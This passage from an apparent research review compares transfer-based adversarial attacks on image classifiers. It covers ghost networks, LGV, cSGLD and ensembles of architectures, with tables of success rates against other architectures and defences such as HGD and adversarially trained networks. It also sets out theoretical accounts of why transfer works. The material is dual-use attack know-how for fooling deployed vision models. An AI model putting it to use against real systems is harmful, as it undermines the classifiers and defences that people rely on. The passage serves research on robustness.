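| Snapshot ensembles | 2.9 | 5.4 | 18.8 | 26.8 |

SWAG performs about as well as cSGLD with up to ten networks, but worse with more. A test with only a few networks could therefore make the two kinds of method look equally good.

The theory of Yao and colleagues allows for the same effect. The term in their bound that depends on how the surrogates are related has the form

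$$\sqrt{\frac{c_1 \ln H + c_2}{N}},$$

where c₁ and c₂ do not depend on N, and H measures how far the joint distribution of the networks' weights departs from independence. For independent networks, ln H is zero and the term shrinks as N grows. If every new copy comes from the same base network, each one adds to the dependence, and ln H can grow in proportion to N. The fraction then approaches a constant and the term stops shrinking. This is only an upper bound, so it permits a ceiling on transfer without proving that there is one.

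An attack that uses one network per step is also limited by its number of steps, so a ten-step attack can use at most ten networks. Gubri and colleagues drew no more than 50 networks from SWAG because their attacks had 50 steps. They suggest combining several training runs to get past the limit set by correlation between networks.

### The value of erosion and weight noise

There seems to be no published T-DEE for ghost networks, weight noise or any similar perturbation of a single trained network. The 2020 paper does test ghosts on the right kind of target, though, with one ResNet-50 as the base and another as the target. Both the ordinary network and a shorter cSGLD run had 135 epochs of training. The transfer rates, in percent, were:

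| Surrogate | I-FGSM | MI-FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| One ResNet-50 | 47.8 | 55.1 |
| Ghosts of one ResNet-50 | 67.0 | 71.3 |
| Nine cSGLD networks | 78.7 | 82.9 |
| Ghosts of the nine cSGLD networks | 87.3 | 89.5 |

For the same amount of training, cSGLD beats ghost networks by about 12 points. Combining the two by eroding the cSGLD networks raises the I-FGSM rate by another 8.6 points, whereas eroding LGV's networks slightly lowers it.

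The earlier transfer rates for one, two and five independent networks give a rough estimate of how many the ghosts are equivalent to. Compared directly with those rates, the ghosts' 67.0% corresponds to 1.6 independent ResNet-50s. But the intact network here had a lower transfer rate than the one in the earlier table (47.8%, against 57.8%). Adding the ghosts' gain of 19.2 points to the higher figure gives 77.0%, which corresponds to about 2.4 networks.

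The same two calculations, applied to the LGV experiments, estimate that ghosts are worth 1.4 to 2.3 independent networks and weight noise 1.2 to 1.9. Those experiments used the same attack, budget and number of steps, but different images. The estimates are crude, but all are far below 50, the number of variants each method used (a new one at each step). They also apply only to targets with the surrogate's architecture, so they do not contradict the result in M5, where thirty ghosts outperformed three trained networks.

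LGV would score much higher. Its 95.4% exceeds the 92.8% for five independent networks, even though its test images seem to have been harder to attack. However, a high T-DEE does not require diverse surrogates, since a single network with LGV's averaged weights is worth about 3.7 independent ResNet-50s on the same rough scale.

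## Can variants of one network replace models of other architectures?

Variants of one network can replace models of other architectures to some extent. Randomly perturbing a trained ResNet-50 helps only a little in attacks on vision transformers, but training it further helps a lot. Attacks made with variants of one fine-tuned ResNet-50 can fool unfamiliar networks more often than attacks made with four ordinary networks of different architectures combined. Models of other architectures are still hard to replace on some targets, and the best results come from making variants of several architectures.

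### One ResNet-50 against four convolutional networks

The broadest recent comparison is the 2026 benchmark of Wang and colleagues, with a budget of 16 and ten steps. Its plain ensemble attacks ResNet-50, VGG-16, MobileNet-v2 and Inception-v3 together at every step. These four cannot serve as test targets for that ensemble, so the fairest comparison uses the four transformer-type targets (ViT, PiT, Visformer and Swin), although Visformer is partly convolutional. The table shows average success rates in percent, on those four and on five defended systems:

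| Attack | Trained networks | Transformer-type targets | Defended targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | one ResNet-50 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
| Ghost Networks | probably one ResNet-50 | 24.7 | 34.5 |
| LGV | probably one ResNet-50 | 44.6 | 44.1 |
| Plain ensemble | four architectures | 54.4 | 50.4 |
| MBA (the Bayesian attack) | one or four | 71.0 | 56.6 |

Going from one ResNet-50 to four architectures adds 31.6 points on the transformers. Ghost networks add only 1.9 points, while LGV adds 21.8, about two thirds of the gain from four architectures, even though LGV is much weaker on targets unlike its base network. MBA beats the plain four-architecture ensemble on each of the four transformers, by between 8 and 22 points.

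The ghost-network average depends heavily on the suspicious 9.9% on Swin. Without Swin, ghosts add 8.6 points to MI-FGSM and the four architectures add 29.7, so ghosts provide a little under a third of the benefit of the four architectures. The average that Wang and colleagues report for ghost networks includes the 9.9%, so if that figure is wrong, the mistake happened before they calculated the average and isn't just a misprint in the table.

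A more serious uncertainty is whether MBA also used only ResNet-50. Unlike ghost networks and LGV, it fooled all four of the networks listed in the benchmark's heading on at least 96.5% of images, which could happen with either one base network or four. A single ResNet-50 is plausible, because Li, Guo and colleagues used one in their own experiments with half the budget and fooled VGG-19 and MobileNet-v2 more than 97% of the time, and Inception-v3 73% of the time. But if the benchmark did fine-tune all four networks, its 71.0% can't show whether one architecture can replace the others.

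Wang and colleagues conclude that self-ensembles such as ghost networks tend to do worse than other ensembles, largely because their members are not diverse enough. Ghost networks do tend to do worse, but the explanation is an interpretation, since the benchmark does not measure diversity. However, LGV and MBA also build their ensembles from variants of a trained network, and MBA has the highest average of all the ensemble attacks.

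The benchmark also includes four more elaborate ways to attack the same four networks:

| Attack on the four networks | How it combines them | Transformer-type targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | equal weights | 54.4 |
| SVRE | corrects the average gradient for differences between the networks | 54.2 |
| AdaEA | adjusts each network's weight and reduces conflicts between gradients | 54.1 |
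| SMER | attacks the networks in turn, with learned weights | 55.3 |
| CWA | looks for weaknesses that the networks share | 39.7 |

None of these methods gains even one point over equal weights, and CWA loses almost 15. This is hard to reconcile with the claim by Wang and colleagues that adaptive weights and adjusted gradients outperform simple averaging. On these targets, changing the four networks matters much more than changing how the attack combines them.

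The attacks are harder to tell apart on the defended targets. Wang and colleagues count every misclassified image as a success, presumably including those that a defended network would get wrong without an attack. Even plain I-FGSM succeeds on 39.7% of images against the adversarially trained network, and MBA reaches only 48.6%. The differences are clearer on HGD, a defence that removes adversarial noise before classifying the image. MI-FGSM on one ResNet-50 has a success rate of 17.9%, ghost networks 26.3%, the plain ensemble of four architectures 63.0% and MBA 90.8%. The plain ensemble beats MBA on only one defence, an image purifier called NRP (93.8% against 82.3%).

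### A fine-tuned ResNet-50 against ordinary ensembles

Li, Guo and colleagues made a similar comparison in 2023, and in their case there is no doubt about the base network. They fine-tuned one ResNet-50 with their Bayesian method and compared it with two attacks on four ordinary networks: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, MobileNet and MNASNet. One attack was the plain ensemble and the other was SVRE. The budget was 8. The table shows transfer rates in percent, with the averages covering seven targets outside the ensemble:

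| Surrogates | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 | DenseNet | SENet | PNASNet | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One intact ResNet-50 | 39.22 | 29.18 | 35.58 | 17.66 | 12.80 | 26.83 |
| Four architectures, plain ensemble | 63.68 | 48.14 | 56.42 | 35.96 | 32.46 | 46.58 |
| Four architectures, SVRE | 73.12 | 60.00 | 66.50 | 46.44 | 43.08 | 57.52 |
| One fine-tuned ResNet-50 | 97.79 | 97.13 | 98.02 | 85.41 | 77.60 | 92.21 |
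| Fine-tuned ResNet-50 and MobileNet, SVRE | 98.74 | 97.69 | 99.04 | 88.27 | 80.25 | 93.69 |

The fine-tuned ResNet-50 beats the better of the two ensembles by almost 35 points. Several of the targets are closely related to ResNet-50, which favours it, but this cannot explain the whole gap, because the lead is also about 35 points on PNASNet, whose design is quite different.

The comparison is still somewhat unfair to the ensembles, because the Bayesian attack not only uses many variants of one architecture but also trains each variant to be a better surrogate, while the four ordinary networks have had no such training. Isolating the value of architecture would require fine-tuning all four in the same way and comparing them with the fine-tuned ResNet-50.

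Li, Guo and colleagues came close to testing this when they combined their method with ensembles of two architectures. Adding a MobileNet raised the average success rate from 92.21% to 93.11% with the plain ensemble and to 93.69% with SVRE. The SVRE gain is only 1.5 points, but it removes about a fifth of the remaining failures. The improvement was largest on SENet and PNASNet, the two targets that had been hardest to attack. A smaller budget would have left more room for a second architecture to help.

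The ensembles also included MNASNet and MobileNet, small networks designed for phones, and at least MNASNet makes a poor surrogate. When Gubri and colleagues attacked a single MNASNet with a budget of 4, the examples fooled a DenseNet-121 only 7.8% of the time, compared with 23.4% for examples made on a ResNet-50. Four strong surrogates might have done considerably better than these four.

Fine-tuning does not explain the whole result, though. The ordinary ResNet-50, with random noise on its weights and no further training, had an average transfer rate of 61.9% on VGG-19, ResNet-152 and DenseNet, compared with 56.1% for the plain ensemble and 66.5% for SVRE. So noisy copies of one network were about as useful as the four architectures, but this depends on the unusually large gains from weight noise that Li, Guo and colleagues found. Gubri and colleagues found much smaller gains.

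Transformers are harder to attack at this budget. Li, Guo and colleagues used the fine-tuned ResNet-50 to attack ViT-B, DeiT-B, Swin-B and BEiT, with an average success rate of 29.2%, compared with 13.8% for LGV and 4.9% for plain I-FGSM. That is about six times the I-FGSM rate, but more than two thirds of the attacks still failed. They did not test their ensembles on these transformers. The benchmark's 71.0% is due in large part to its larger budget and different set of transformers.

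### One long training run against four architectures

The experiments that Gubri and colleagues ran with cSGLD, which collects networks during one long training run with restarts, allow a more even comparison. They used five ImageNet architectures: ResNet-50, ResNeXt-50, DenseNet-121, MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0. In one set of tests they held out each architecture in turn as the target and attacked the other four. In another, they used a single architecture for the surrogates. Every training run lasted 135 epochs, whether it produced one ordinary network or nine cSGLD networks. With I-FGSM and a budget of 4, the transfer rates in percent were:

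| Target | One ResNet-50 | cSGLD, ResNet-50 only | One network from each of the other four architectures | cSGLD on each of the other four architectures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNeXt-50 | 32.2 | 65.2 | 69.0 | 89.8 |
| DenseNet-121 | 23.4 | 61.5 | 61.0 | 90.9 |
| MNASNet | 22.6 | 51.8 | 82.3 | 95.9 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 12.6 | 31.1 | 49.7 | 79.4 |

Nine networks from one ResNet-50 training run work about as well as models of four architectures against ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, with a quarter of the training and a quarter of the computation per attack step. Against MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0, they do 19 to 30 points worse than the four-architecture set.

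The obvious explanation for the MNASNet result is that the four surrogates used against it include EfficientNet-B0, and adversarial examples made on EfficientNet-B0 alone can fool MNASNet 60.1% of the time. An attacker who collects several architectures is more likely to have one that resembles the target.

None of the other four architectures is a good surrogate for EfficientNet-B0 on its own. Adversarial examples made with just one of them fool it between 11.1% and 13.4% of the time, but examples made with all four together fool it 49.7% of the time. No cSGLD run on a single one of these architectures exceeds 35.1%, so variants of one architecture don't fully reproduce the benefit of combining different ones.

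How much variants help also depends on the base network. On a ResNet-50, cSGLD more than doubles the transfer rate to DenseNet-121, from 23.4% to 61.5%. On an MNASNet, it raises the rate only from 7.8% to 8.3%. Using several architectures protects an attacker who knows nothing about the target from relying solely on a base network like MNASNet, whose variants add almost nothing.

The last column of the table has the highest value for every target. Replacing each ordinary network with a cSGLD run on the same architecture adds between 14 and 30 points without lengthening the training or the attack. Gubri and colleagues take this as a sign that an attacker can learn something about networks of one architecture from the variation between networks of another.

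### Where independent networks do better

On CIFAR-10, Gubri and colleagues also trained four independent networks of each architecture, which took four times as much training as one cSGLD run. These networks clearly beat cSGLD when the held-out target was a VGG. On VGG-16, the transfer rate was 44.99% with one ordinary network from each of the other four architectures, 49.19% with one cSGLD run on each, and 59.80% with four independent networks of each. On VGG-19, it was 45.17% with cSGLD and 59.08% with the independent networks. These attacks capped the change to each pixel value. When the cap was on the overall length of the change, cSGLD did better on VGG-16, with 45.96% against 40.89% for the independent networks, but there the attack on ordinary networks suffers from vanishing gradients.

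Both sets of surrogates in these tests used four architectures, including the other VGG, which has almost the same design as the target. Virtual surrogates can therefore fall short of independent ones even when both span several architectures. On the two PreResNet targets, cSGLD was within about half a point of the independent surrogates.

The tests with surrogates of a single architecture give a fuller picture. These are transfer rates in percent, with the cap on each pixel value:

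| Surrogate architecture | Target | One network | One cSGLD run | Four independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreResNet-110 | PreResNet-164 | 74.57 | 88.48 | 92.25 |
| PreResNet-110 | WideResNet | 47.59 | 62.95 | 72.64 |
| PreResNet-110 | VGG-16 | 22.26 | 26.32 | 38.24 |
| VGG-16 | PreResNet-110 | 35.57 | 66.97 | 52.59 |
| VGG-16 | WideResNet | 26.77 | 50.52 | 41.34 |
| VGG-16 | VGG-19 | 35.82 | 37.91 | 68.53 |

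The first three rows suggest that virtual surrogates are less useful when the target is less similar to them. With PreResNet-110 as the surrogate, cSGLD provides 79% of the benefit of three more independent networks when the target is a deeper PreResNet. This share falls to 61% for WideResNet, which is also a residual network, and to 25% for VGG-16, which has no skip connections.

The other three rows contradict this. With VGG-16 as the surrogate, cSGLD beats four independent networks on both residual targets but loses badly on VGG-19, the target most similar to VGG-16. Throughout the table, cSGLD does poorly on VGG targets, whatever the surrogate.

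The training procedure may be responsible. Gubri and colleagues trained the independent surrogates exactly as they trained the targets, whereas cSGLD uses a different learning-rate schedule and adds noise. The VGG targets reached only about 84% accuracy, compared with 92% or 93% for the residual networks, so this procedure seems to have suited them poorly. Independent surrogates trained the same way could share weaknesses with them that cSGLD networks lack. If so, the 59.80% is partly due to knowing how the target was trained, which a real attacker may not know.

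### Ghosts of several architectures

Random perturbation remains useful to an attacker who already has several architectures. In Li and colleagues' tests of ghost networks, they held out one of their six ordinary networks at a time and attacked the other five together. In the ghost version, each of the five turned into a new ghost at every step, so the attack still needed only five gradients per step. The budget was 8, and the transfer rates in percent with MI-FGSM were:

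| Held-out target | Five intact networks | New ghosts of the same five |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.32 | 87.14 |
| ResNet-101 | 79.14 | 86.14 |
| ResNet-152 | 77.26 | 84.64 |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 64.24 | 74.18 |
| Inception-v3 | 72.22 | 82.06 |
| Inception-v4 | 66.64 | 79.18 |

When one of the three ResNets is held out, the other two remain among the surrogates, and ghosts add 7 to 8 points. When one of the other three networks is held out, ghosts add 10 to 13. Without momentum the gains are larger, averaging 11.8 points instead of 9.1.

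Ghosts help no less when the attacker has five real networks than when it has one. Ghosts of a single base network added 7.0 points on average across the six base networks, though that test averaged over more targets, including three that are hard to fool. If ghosts were only a substitute for real architectures, they should help less once the attacker has five, so real architectures and random perturbations seem to contribute different things, or at least neither had come close to exhausting the possible improvement.

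Li and colleagues also attacked all six ordinary networks and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the three adversarially trained ones. Ghosts raised the transfer rates from 17–30% to 21–40%. The targets kept the same order of difficulty, and almost four in five attacks on the hardest one still failed.

Their last test reran the winning attack from the NeurIPS 2017 adversarial competition, which Dong and colleagues had submitted. That attack combines eight networks, four of them adversarially trained. Seven have equal weight and the eighth has a quarter as much. It takes ten steps, with a budget of 4, 8, 12 or 16 chosen at random. Li and colleagues replaced the eight networks with ghosts and tested the result on 5,000 images against the three best defences from the competition (success rates in percent):

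| Defence | Winning attack | With ghosts |
|---|---|---|
| TsAIL | 13.60 | 14.80 |
| iyswim | 43.20 | 52.28 |
| Anil Thomas | 43.90 | 51.68 |
| Average | 33.57 | 39.59 |

The average rises by 6 points, almost all of it from two of the three defences. The third, TsAIL, uses the HGD denoiser that is also in the 2026 benchmark, and loses only 1.2 points. In that benchmark, adding ghosts to one ResNet-50 raised the success rate on HGD by 8.4 points, while using four architectures raised it by 45 points. For this defence, at least, the choice of trained networks matters much more than random changes to them.

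### What each additional real model adds

Liu and colleagues, in their 2024 work on scaling laws, measured the value of real models on a much larger scale. They collected 64 published classifiers, from AlexNet to recent vision transformers, and attacked random selections of between 1 and 64 of them. Their targets were seven other networks, including Swin transformers, ConvNeXts and ResNeXts. The attacks were targeted, with a budget of 8 and 40 steps, and used 100 images and five chosen labels (cat, car, ship, deer and bird). The success rate followed the rule

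$$\text{success rate} = \alpha \log T + C,$$

where T is the number of surrogates. Every doubling of T therefore adds the same number of percentage points. Going from 32 models to 64 gains no more than going from one to two, although it takes 32 more models instead of one.

The slope α depended on the target's architecture and the chosen label, while C also depended on the attack's settings. The fit is good, with typical errors of about 5 or 6 percentage points, based on the mean squared errors that Liu and colleagues report. The rule must eventually fail because success rates cannot exceed 100%. For untargeted attacks, Liu and colleagues had to cut the budget to 2 to see the same pattern, because with larger budgets the success rate soon reached its ceiling.

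Larger ensembles also worked better against defences. Compared with small ones, they raised the success rate by more than 20 points on adversarially trained networks, more than 30 on the purifier DiffPure and more than 70 on HGD. All 64 surrogates were trained normally, so the attacker did not need a defended model.

Simply averaging the gradients makes poor use of so many models. Liu and colleagues found that the average gradient shrank towards zero as they added surrogates, because the gradients of different networks pointed in conflicting directions. Shrinking alone should not stop MI-FGSM, which rescales the gradient and uses only its signs. But the average also becomes a poor direction for each individual surrogate. If all the gradients have the same length and a cosine of ρ with one another, the cosine between the average and any one of them is

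$$\sqrt{\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{T}}.$$

When ρ is 0.02, a typical value for different ImageNet architectures, this falls from 1 for a single model to 0.59 for three models and 0.19 for 64. Each step then makes much less progress on each surrogate, so an attack with few steps may end before it has fooled them all.

Liu and colleagues avoided the problem with a version of CWA, which makes the gradients more similar. With MI-FGSM, the success rate still rose as they added models, but it stayed lower and did not follow the logarithmic rule. In the 2026 benchmark, by contrast, CWA did worst. The benchmark used only four networks and ten steps, and CWA failed to fool one of its own surrogates, ResNet-50, on 13% of images. CWA may need more models and more steps.

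The theory behind the scaling law also explains what variants of one network cannot do. Liu and colleagues prove that if an attacker draws T surrogates independently from one distribution of models, the resulting adversarial example approaches the best one for that distribution as T grows. The remaining shortfall in loss shrinks in proportion to 1/T. They use the theorem only as motivation, because published models are not independent draws from a single distribution.

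Virtual surrogates are limited by the distribution they are drawn from. Drawing more noisy copies of a ResNet-50 brings the adversarial example closer to the best one for noisy ResNet-50s, but none of those copies will be a transformer. Li, Guo and colleagues found that sampling more networks from their fine-tuned ResNet-50 increased transfer, but that improvement is limited by how well the best example for those networks works on other architectures. Raising the limit requires changing the distribution, which fine-tuning can do.

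## Do virtual ensembles work through diversity or through a smoother loss?

Virtual ensembles seem to work through both diversity and a smoother loss. In the LGV experiments, replacing the base network with a flatter one provides most of the gain when the target has the same architecture, while variety among the saved networks matters more when the target has a very different architecture. The two effects also reinforce each other, because a flat network still classifies well under larger perturbations, so its copies can vary more.

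If virtual ensembles work through diversity, the variety stops the attack from fitting the quirks of one network. An attacker should then want variants that differ as much as possible while still classifying well.

The second explanation is smoothing. Gubri and colleagues propose that the target's loss, as a function of the image, has roughly the same shape as the surrogate's but is shifted sideways. An example on a broad plateau would then be more likely to keep a high loss on the target than one on a narrow peak.

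Suppose an image has a single pixel and the surrogate's loss is zero except on two plateaus. The narrow plateau has a height of 10 and extends 1 unit either side of its centre, and the broad one has a height of 8 and extends 5 units. An ordinary attack moves the pixel to the narrow plateau because the loss is higher there. But if the target's loss is the same curve shifted by 2 units, it is 0 at the centre of the surrogate's narrow plateau and still 8 at the centre of the broad one. Now suppose the attack averages the loss over many variants of the surrogate, each shifted at random by up to 3 units either way. Only a third of the variants still have a high loss at the centre of the narrow plateau, so the average there falls to 3.3. The average at the centre of the broad plateau is still 8, so the attack now moves the pixel there.

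Every variant in this example has a loss as sharp as the original's. The average is smooth only because the variants differ, so the diversity and smoothness explanations overlap for any ensemble. Separating them requires a single network whose loss is flat without averaging.

### A flat network without variety

The average of LGV's 40 saved sets of weights is such a network. Gubri and colleagues measured its sharpness on 10,000 training images using the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue is the curvature in the sharpest direction, and its trace is the total curvature across all directions.

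| Network | Largest eigenvalue | Trace |
|---|---|---|
| Base network | 558 | 16,258 |
| Single saved LGV network | 168 | 4,295 |
| Average of the LGV weights | 30 | 1,837 |

Near a minimum, moving the weights a distance d in a direction with curvature λ raises the loss by about λd²/2. A step of 0.1 in the sharpest direction therefore adds about 2.8 to the base network's loss and 0.15 to the averaged network's. Moving a distance of 100 in random directions raises the loss by 6.67 for the base network, 1.12 for a single saved network and 0.40 for the averaged network.

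Curvature in weight space, like the effect of random noise, depends on the scale of the weights. The loss around the altered images is more relevant to an attack. For each of 500 images, Gubri and colleagues also mapped the loss on the plane through the original image, an example made with LGV and an example made on the base network, then averaged the maps. The base network's loss had a sharp peak, while LGV's examples lay in a broad region of high loss. The target's loss looked much like LGV's, but shifted sideways. This is the most direct evidence for the shift hypothesis, although it comes from two-dimensional slices of a space with about 150,000 dimensions.

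The averaged network provides most of LGV's gain against another ResNet-50, although it stays fixed during the attack. Large gains therefore don't require variety during the attack. This doesn't prove that flatness causes the gain, since the ten extra epochs of training also changed the network in other ways.

Flatness alone is not enough to make a network a better surrogate. The single saved networks are flatter than the base network in weight space, and a randomly chosen one also produced adversarial examples in flatter regions, but the base network was generally the better surrogate. One possible reason is that the high learning rate leaves each saved network to one side of the flat region, with its own errors that averaging removes. The best single surrogate also may not be the flattest. When Gubri and colleagues moved in a straight line from the averaged network back towards the base,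 the best surrogates for targets in the ResNet family lay between 15% and 54% of the way along. They point out that the loss still looked flat there. Yao and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis in which Fan and colleagues also conclude that flatness alone cannot determine transfer.

### Which variations help

If the averaged network captured everything useful about the ensemble, varying it would not improve transfer. Gubri and colleagues tried several kinds of variation, all with one gradient per step. The table shows transfer rates in percent. Some rows come from separate runs, so differences of one percentage point or less mean little.

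| Centre | Variation during the attack | ResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base network | none | 45.3 | 17.5 | 5.3 |
| Base network | random noise | 60.6 | 22.9 | 6.6 |
| Base network | directions from another LGV run, halved | 73.3 | 32.6 | 9.6 |
| LGV average | none | 84.9 | 44.2 | 12.2 |
| LGV average | random noise | 90.2 | 49.9 | 13.5 |
| LGV average | directions from another LGV run | 94.3 | 62.2 | 18.7 |
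| LGV average | random mixtures of its own directions | 96.0 | 68.6 | 23.5 |
| LGV average | the 40 saved networks | 95.4 | 69.3 | 25.3 |

Adding random noise to the averaged network closes half of its gap to the full LGV set on ResNet-50, but only a tenth on Inception-v3. So the direction of the variation matters, and a flat centre with arbitrary variation cannot explain LGV's results, especially on distant targets.

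Gubri and colleagues borrowed directions from a second LGV run, which started from an independently trained ResNet-50. They subtracted that run's average from each of its saved networks and added the differences to the first run's average. This closed about 90% of the gap on ResNet-50 and half of it on Inception-v3, so the useful directions aren't entirely specific to one training run, though each run's own directions work best. Random mixtures of a run's own directions do nearly as well as the saved networks, so LGV doesn't depend on forty particularly good sets of weights.

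The success of borrowed directions is surprising, because two separately trained networks are not expected to store the same feature in the same unit. Adding one network's deviations to the other's weights, position by position, should be close to adding noise. The size of the deviations may still carry over. Training probably moves some layers more than others, and isotropic noise doesn't reproduce this difference. A simple control would be random noise scaled to match the deviations in each layer.

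Four rows of the table compare the base network with the averaged one, each with and without borrowed directions. On DenseNet-201, averaging alone adds 26.7 points to the base network's rate, borrowed directions alone add 15.1, and both together add 44.7. On Inception-v3, the gains are 6.9, 4.3 and 13.4. On both targets, the combined gain slightly exceeds the sum of the separate ones. On ResNet-50, averaging adds 39.6 points and borrowed directions add 28.0, but the two together add only 49.0 because the rate is then close to 100%. It therefore makes little sense to assign a fixed share of LGV's success to flatness or to variety.

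Flatness also determines how much variety an attacker can use. On the base network, borrowed directions worked best at half their original size. At full size, the success rate was 32.8 points lower on average across the targets and both types of limit on how much the image can change. Random noise follows the same pattern.

Gubri and colleagues also split the variation among LGV's saved networks into perpendicular directions, ranked from most variation to least, and rebuilt the ensemble with more and more of them. Against ResNet-50, the success rate rose almost in proportion to the share of the total variation included. Against Inception-v3, each direction raised the success rate by about the same amount, however small its share of the variation. An attack on a distant architecture thus seems to benefit from many directions, including minor ones, which fits the diversity explanation better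 than the smoother-loss one.

### Is activation noise a poor stand-in for weight noise?

Gubri and colleagues suspect that ghost networks work by crudely imitating nearby networks in weight space, which LGV samples directly. For skip erosion on a ResNet-50, the connection is closer than an imitation. Let c_l be the product of all the random skip factors before block l, and let u_l = x_l/c_l be the signal with that product removed. The eroded block then becomes

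$$u_{l+1} = u_l + \frac{1}{c_{l+1}}\,F(c_l u_l, W_l).$$

This is a residual block with an ordinary skip connection. Applying the factors c_l and 1/c_{l+1} is equivalent to rescaling the weights of the block's first and last layers, respectively. With a matching change to the final classifier, the ghost computes exactly the same function as an intact network with rescaled weights. A ghost of ResNet-50 is therefore a point in weight space, though erosion can produce only the points determined by 16 random numbers.

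In a convolutional network, no single set of weights has the same effect as a dropout mask, because a convolution uses the same weights at every position in the image, while the mask varies from position to position.

Skip erosion explores weight space better than random noise but worse than directions from training. With an ordinary ResNet-50 at the centre, directions taken from LGV beat ghost networks by about 9 points on another ResNet-50 and 8 on DenseNet-201. That comparison supports Gubri and colleagues' view, though they base it mainly on weaker evidence, the drop of 0.9 to 2.9 points that erosion caused in LGV's rates.

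In their 2020 paper, Gubri and colleagues had found that erosion helped cSGLD, which also samples weights. The rates below are for I-FGSM, in percent:

| Target | cSGLD | cSGLD with erosion |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 78.71 | 87.33 |
| ResNeXt-50 | 65.11 | 76.00 |
| DenseNet-121 | 61.49 | 71.67 |
| MNASNet | 51.81 | 61.45 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 31.11 | 37.19 |

If erosion were only a lower-compute substitute for weight sampling, it should have added little here. One difference from LGV is that this cSGLD run supplied nine networks rather than forty. A 50-step attack uses each of the nine five or six times, so new erosion at every step adds variety that LGV may already have. The cSGLD networks also come from the low end of the learning-rate cycle, so they may tolerate erosion better than LGV's less accurate networks.

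A ceiling on the success rate can't explain the conflict, because erosion didn't help LGV even on Inception-v3, where three out of four attacks failed. Repeating the LGV test with weaker erosion, or with only nine saved networks, would help distinguish the other explanations.

The Skip Gradient Method, which weakens the gradient through each block's layers, also fits poorly with the idea of a low-compute substitute. Gubri and colleagues found that adding it to LGV lowered the success rate on ResNet-50 from 95.4% to 86.9% but raised it on Inception-v3 from 25.3% to 31.7%. Changing how gradients pass through the network evidently helps on distant targets in a way that LGV's weights alone do not.

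### The target as a draw from the posterior

In the Bayesian account, Gubri and colleagues start with an attacker who doesn't know the target's weights and cannot query the target. They assume the attacker knows the target's architecture, its training data and a reasonable prior for its weights, meaning a distribution describing which weights are plausible before training. The attacker also knows that the target's owner fitted the weights by maximum likelihood.

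Only the randomness of training then remains, so Gubri and colleagues treat the target's weights as approximately a draw from the posterior p(θ | D), the distribution of plausible weights given the training data D. The best change δ to the image minimises the probability of the correct class, averaged over that distribution:

$$\delta^{*} \in \arg\min_{\lVert\delta\rVert_p \le \epsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim p(\theta\mid D)}\,\big[\,p(y \mid x+\delta,\, \theta)\,\big].$$

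Attacking several networks drawn from the posterior approximates the average over that distribution, whereas attacking one trained network replaces the distribution with a single point.

Training usually includes weight decay, a penalty of λ‖θ‖²/2 on large weights. With N training images, this is equivalent to a Gaussian prior with variance 1/(Nλ) on each weight. For ImageNet's 1.28 million images and a weight decay of 0.0001, the prior's standard deviation is about 0.09. The best random noise for an ordinary ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the useful region around a trained network is far narrower than the prior.

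An attacker who doesn't know the architecture can put a prior on architectures too, and weight each one by how well it explains the training data. Gubri and colleagues treat all their architectures as equally well supported, which they call a strong assumption.

This account includes both smoothing and variety, because draws from around one mode smooth the loss locally and draws from other modes add networks that differ more. It also implies that each region of weights should appear in the ensemble as often as training would end there. This rule assumes that ordinary training behaves like a draw from the posterior. Gubri and colleagues cite experiments by Mingard and colleagues in which the two were strongly correlated, but acknowledge that there is no definitive proof. They also suggest that adversarially trained targets might lie outside the distribution that the surrogates represent.

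LGV doesn't fit the account well, because surrogates that resemble draws from the target's distribution should be about as accurate as the target. LGV's networks together classify 70.8% of test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the ResNet-50 target, yet they reach a transfer rate of 95.4%. Nine cSGLD networks, collected to approximate the posterior, reach a transfer rate of 78.7% with the same budget and number of steps. The two experiments used different images, but an ordinary ResNet-50 did slightly worse in the LGV experiment (45.3%, against 47.8%), so easier images probably don't explain LGV's higher rate.

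The account is consistent with this result because it describes the best possible example, which an actual attack may not find in 50 steps. Smoother surrogates could help the attack get closer. If so, the attacker needs surrogates that are easy to attack as well as representative, and the posterior accounts only for how representative they are.

### Interactions between image regions

Zhang and colleagues explain transfer through interactions, the extra effect that regions of the altered image have in combination. If the loss is approximately quadratic around the original image, their calculation simplifies. The interaction between regions a and b, treating each as one number, is

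$$I_{ab} \approx \delta_a H_{ab}\,\delta_b, \qquad \sum_{a,b} I_{ab} \approx \delta^{\mathsf T} H\,\delta.$$

Here δ is the change to the image, H is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the image, and the sum includes each region's interaction with itself. The total interaction is therefore the curvature of the loss along the change, times the change's squared length. In this approximation, an attack with small interactions moves in a direction where the loss is smooth, so the interaction explanation is partly a version of the smoothing explanation.

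The same approximation explains why attacks with many steps overfit. Zhang and colleagues compare one large step of size β with a very large number of tiny steps that add up to β, both without clipping or signs. Along a direction with curvature λ, the many small steps move the image further by a factor of

$$\frac{e^{\beta\lambda}-1}{\beta\lambda}.$$

The factor is 1 where the curvature is zero, 3.2 where βλ is 2, and 13.4 where βλ is 4. Small steps therefore favour the directions in which the surrogate's loss curves most sharply, and a slightly different network may not share those directions.

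Zhang and colleagues connect this to how the surrogate spreads probability over the incorrect classes. If its second most likely class for a photograph of a cat is "dog", the attack tends to push the image towards "dog", which may have little effect on a target whose second most likely class is "horse". If the surrogate spreads its remaining probability more evenly over similar classes, the attack mostly moves the image away from "cat", which should work on both networks. They prove that more even predictions go with smaller interactions, under further assumptions about the network.

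For ghost networks, Zhang and colleagues give a looser argument than the word "prove" in their paper's title suggests. They reason that dropout erosion roughly resembles the Skip Gradient Method, which they treat as a kind of dropout on the gradient, and they rely on their earlier finding that dropout weakens interactions. They treat skip erosion as roughly equivalent to adding noise to the network's output, which they argue makes its predictions more even. Their proofs also assume that the attack barely changes which units are active, and usually omit the sign function that I-FGSM and MI-FGSM apply at every step.

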